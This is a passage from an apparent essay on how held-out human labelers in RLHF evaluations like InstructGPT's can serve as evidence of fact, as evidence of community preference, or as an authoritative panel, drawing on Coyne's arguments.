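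If labelers provide evidence about facts, a held-out group is a second source of that evidence. Suppose each group correctly judges whether an answer is correct 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the groups agree, the probability that they are right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If they always make the same errors, the probability stays at 80%. Everything the groups share therefore makes their agreement weaker evidence, and a developer would do better to recruit held-out labelers with different training, more time or access to other sources.

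Labelers can also provide evidence of what a community prefers, such as whether people find a joke offensive. Two representative samples with similar win rates then support each other, as two opinion polls would. Coyne considers inter-labeler agreement the wrong test in such cases, because a divided sample may accurately reflect a divided community. The 77.3% agreement among InstructGPT's held-out labelers would not count for or against them. Their recruitment would matter a great deal, however, because a sample from two vendors mainly represents the people those vendors can reach.

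The third role, in which labelers have authority, is the furthest from current practice. A second group can show that the outcome didn't depend on who happened to serve, but it can't prove the first group right, since the first group's decision counts because of whom it represents. If a second panel drawn in the same way also prefers the model, people who served on neither panel have less reason to complain that a different draw would have gone their way. If it prefers the baseline, the developer needs a rule for deciding which panel prevails.

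This argument requires panels that represent the people affected and a developer who agrees to accept their decisions. InstructGPT's labelers were not such a panel, and Ouyang and colleagues write that they are not presenting researchers, labelers or customers as the right source of preferences. Screening labelers for agreement with the researchers would also undermine any authority the labelers had, and Coyne calls a combination of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent".

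A single labeling task can mix these roles unintentionally. InstructGPT's final instructions gave labelers the designers' ranking of the three criteria but invited them to use their own preferences in borderline cases. Coyne warns that labelers who don't know whose standard to apply will produce a mix of different kinds of judgment. Two groups given the same ambiguous instructions could mix those judgments in the same way and so produce the same win rate.

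Coyne recommends separate procedures for different kinds of question. A held-out evaluation could follow the same division, with the designers judging tone, medical experts judging advice on dosage, and a representative sample judging offensiveness. For politically controversial questions, such as whether a model should take a stance or decline to answer, Coyne favors a panel with real authority. The developer would then have several results instead of one win rate, and would still have to decide how to weight them.
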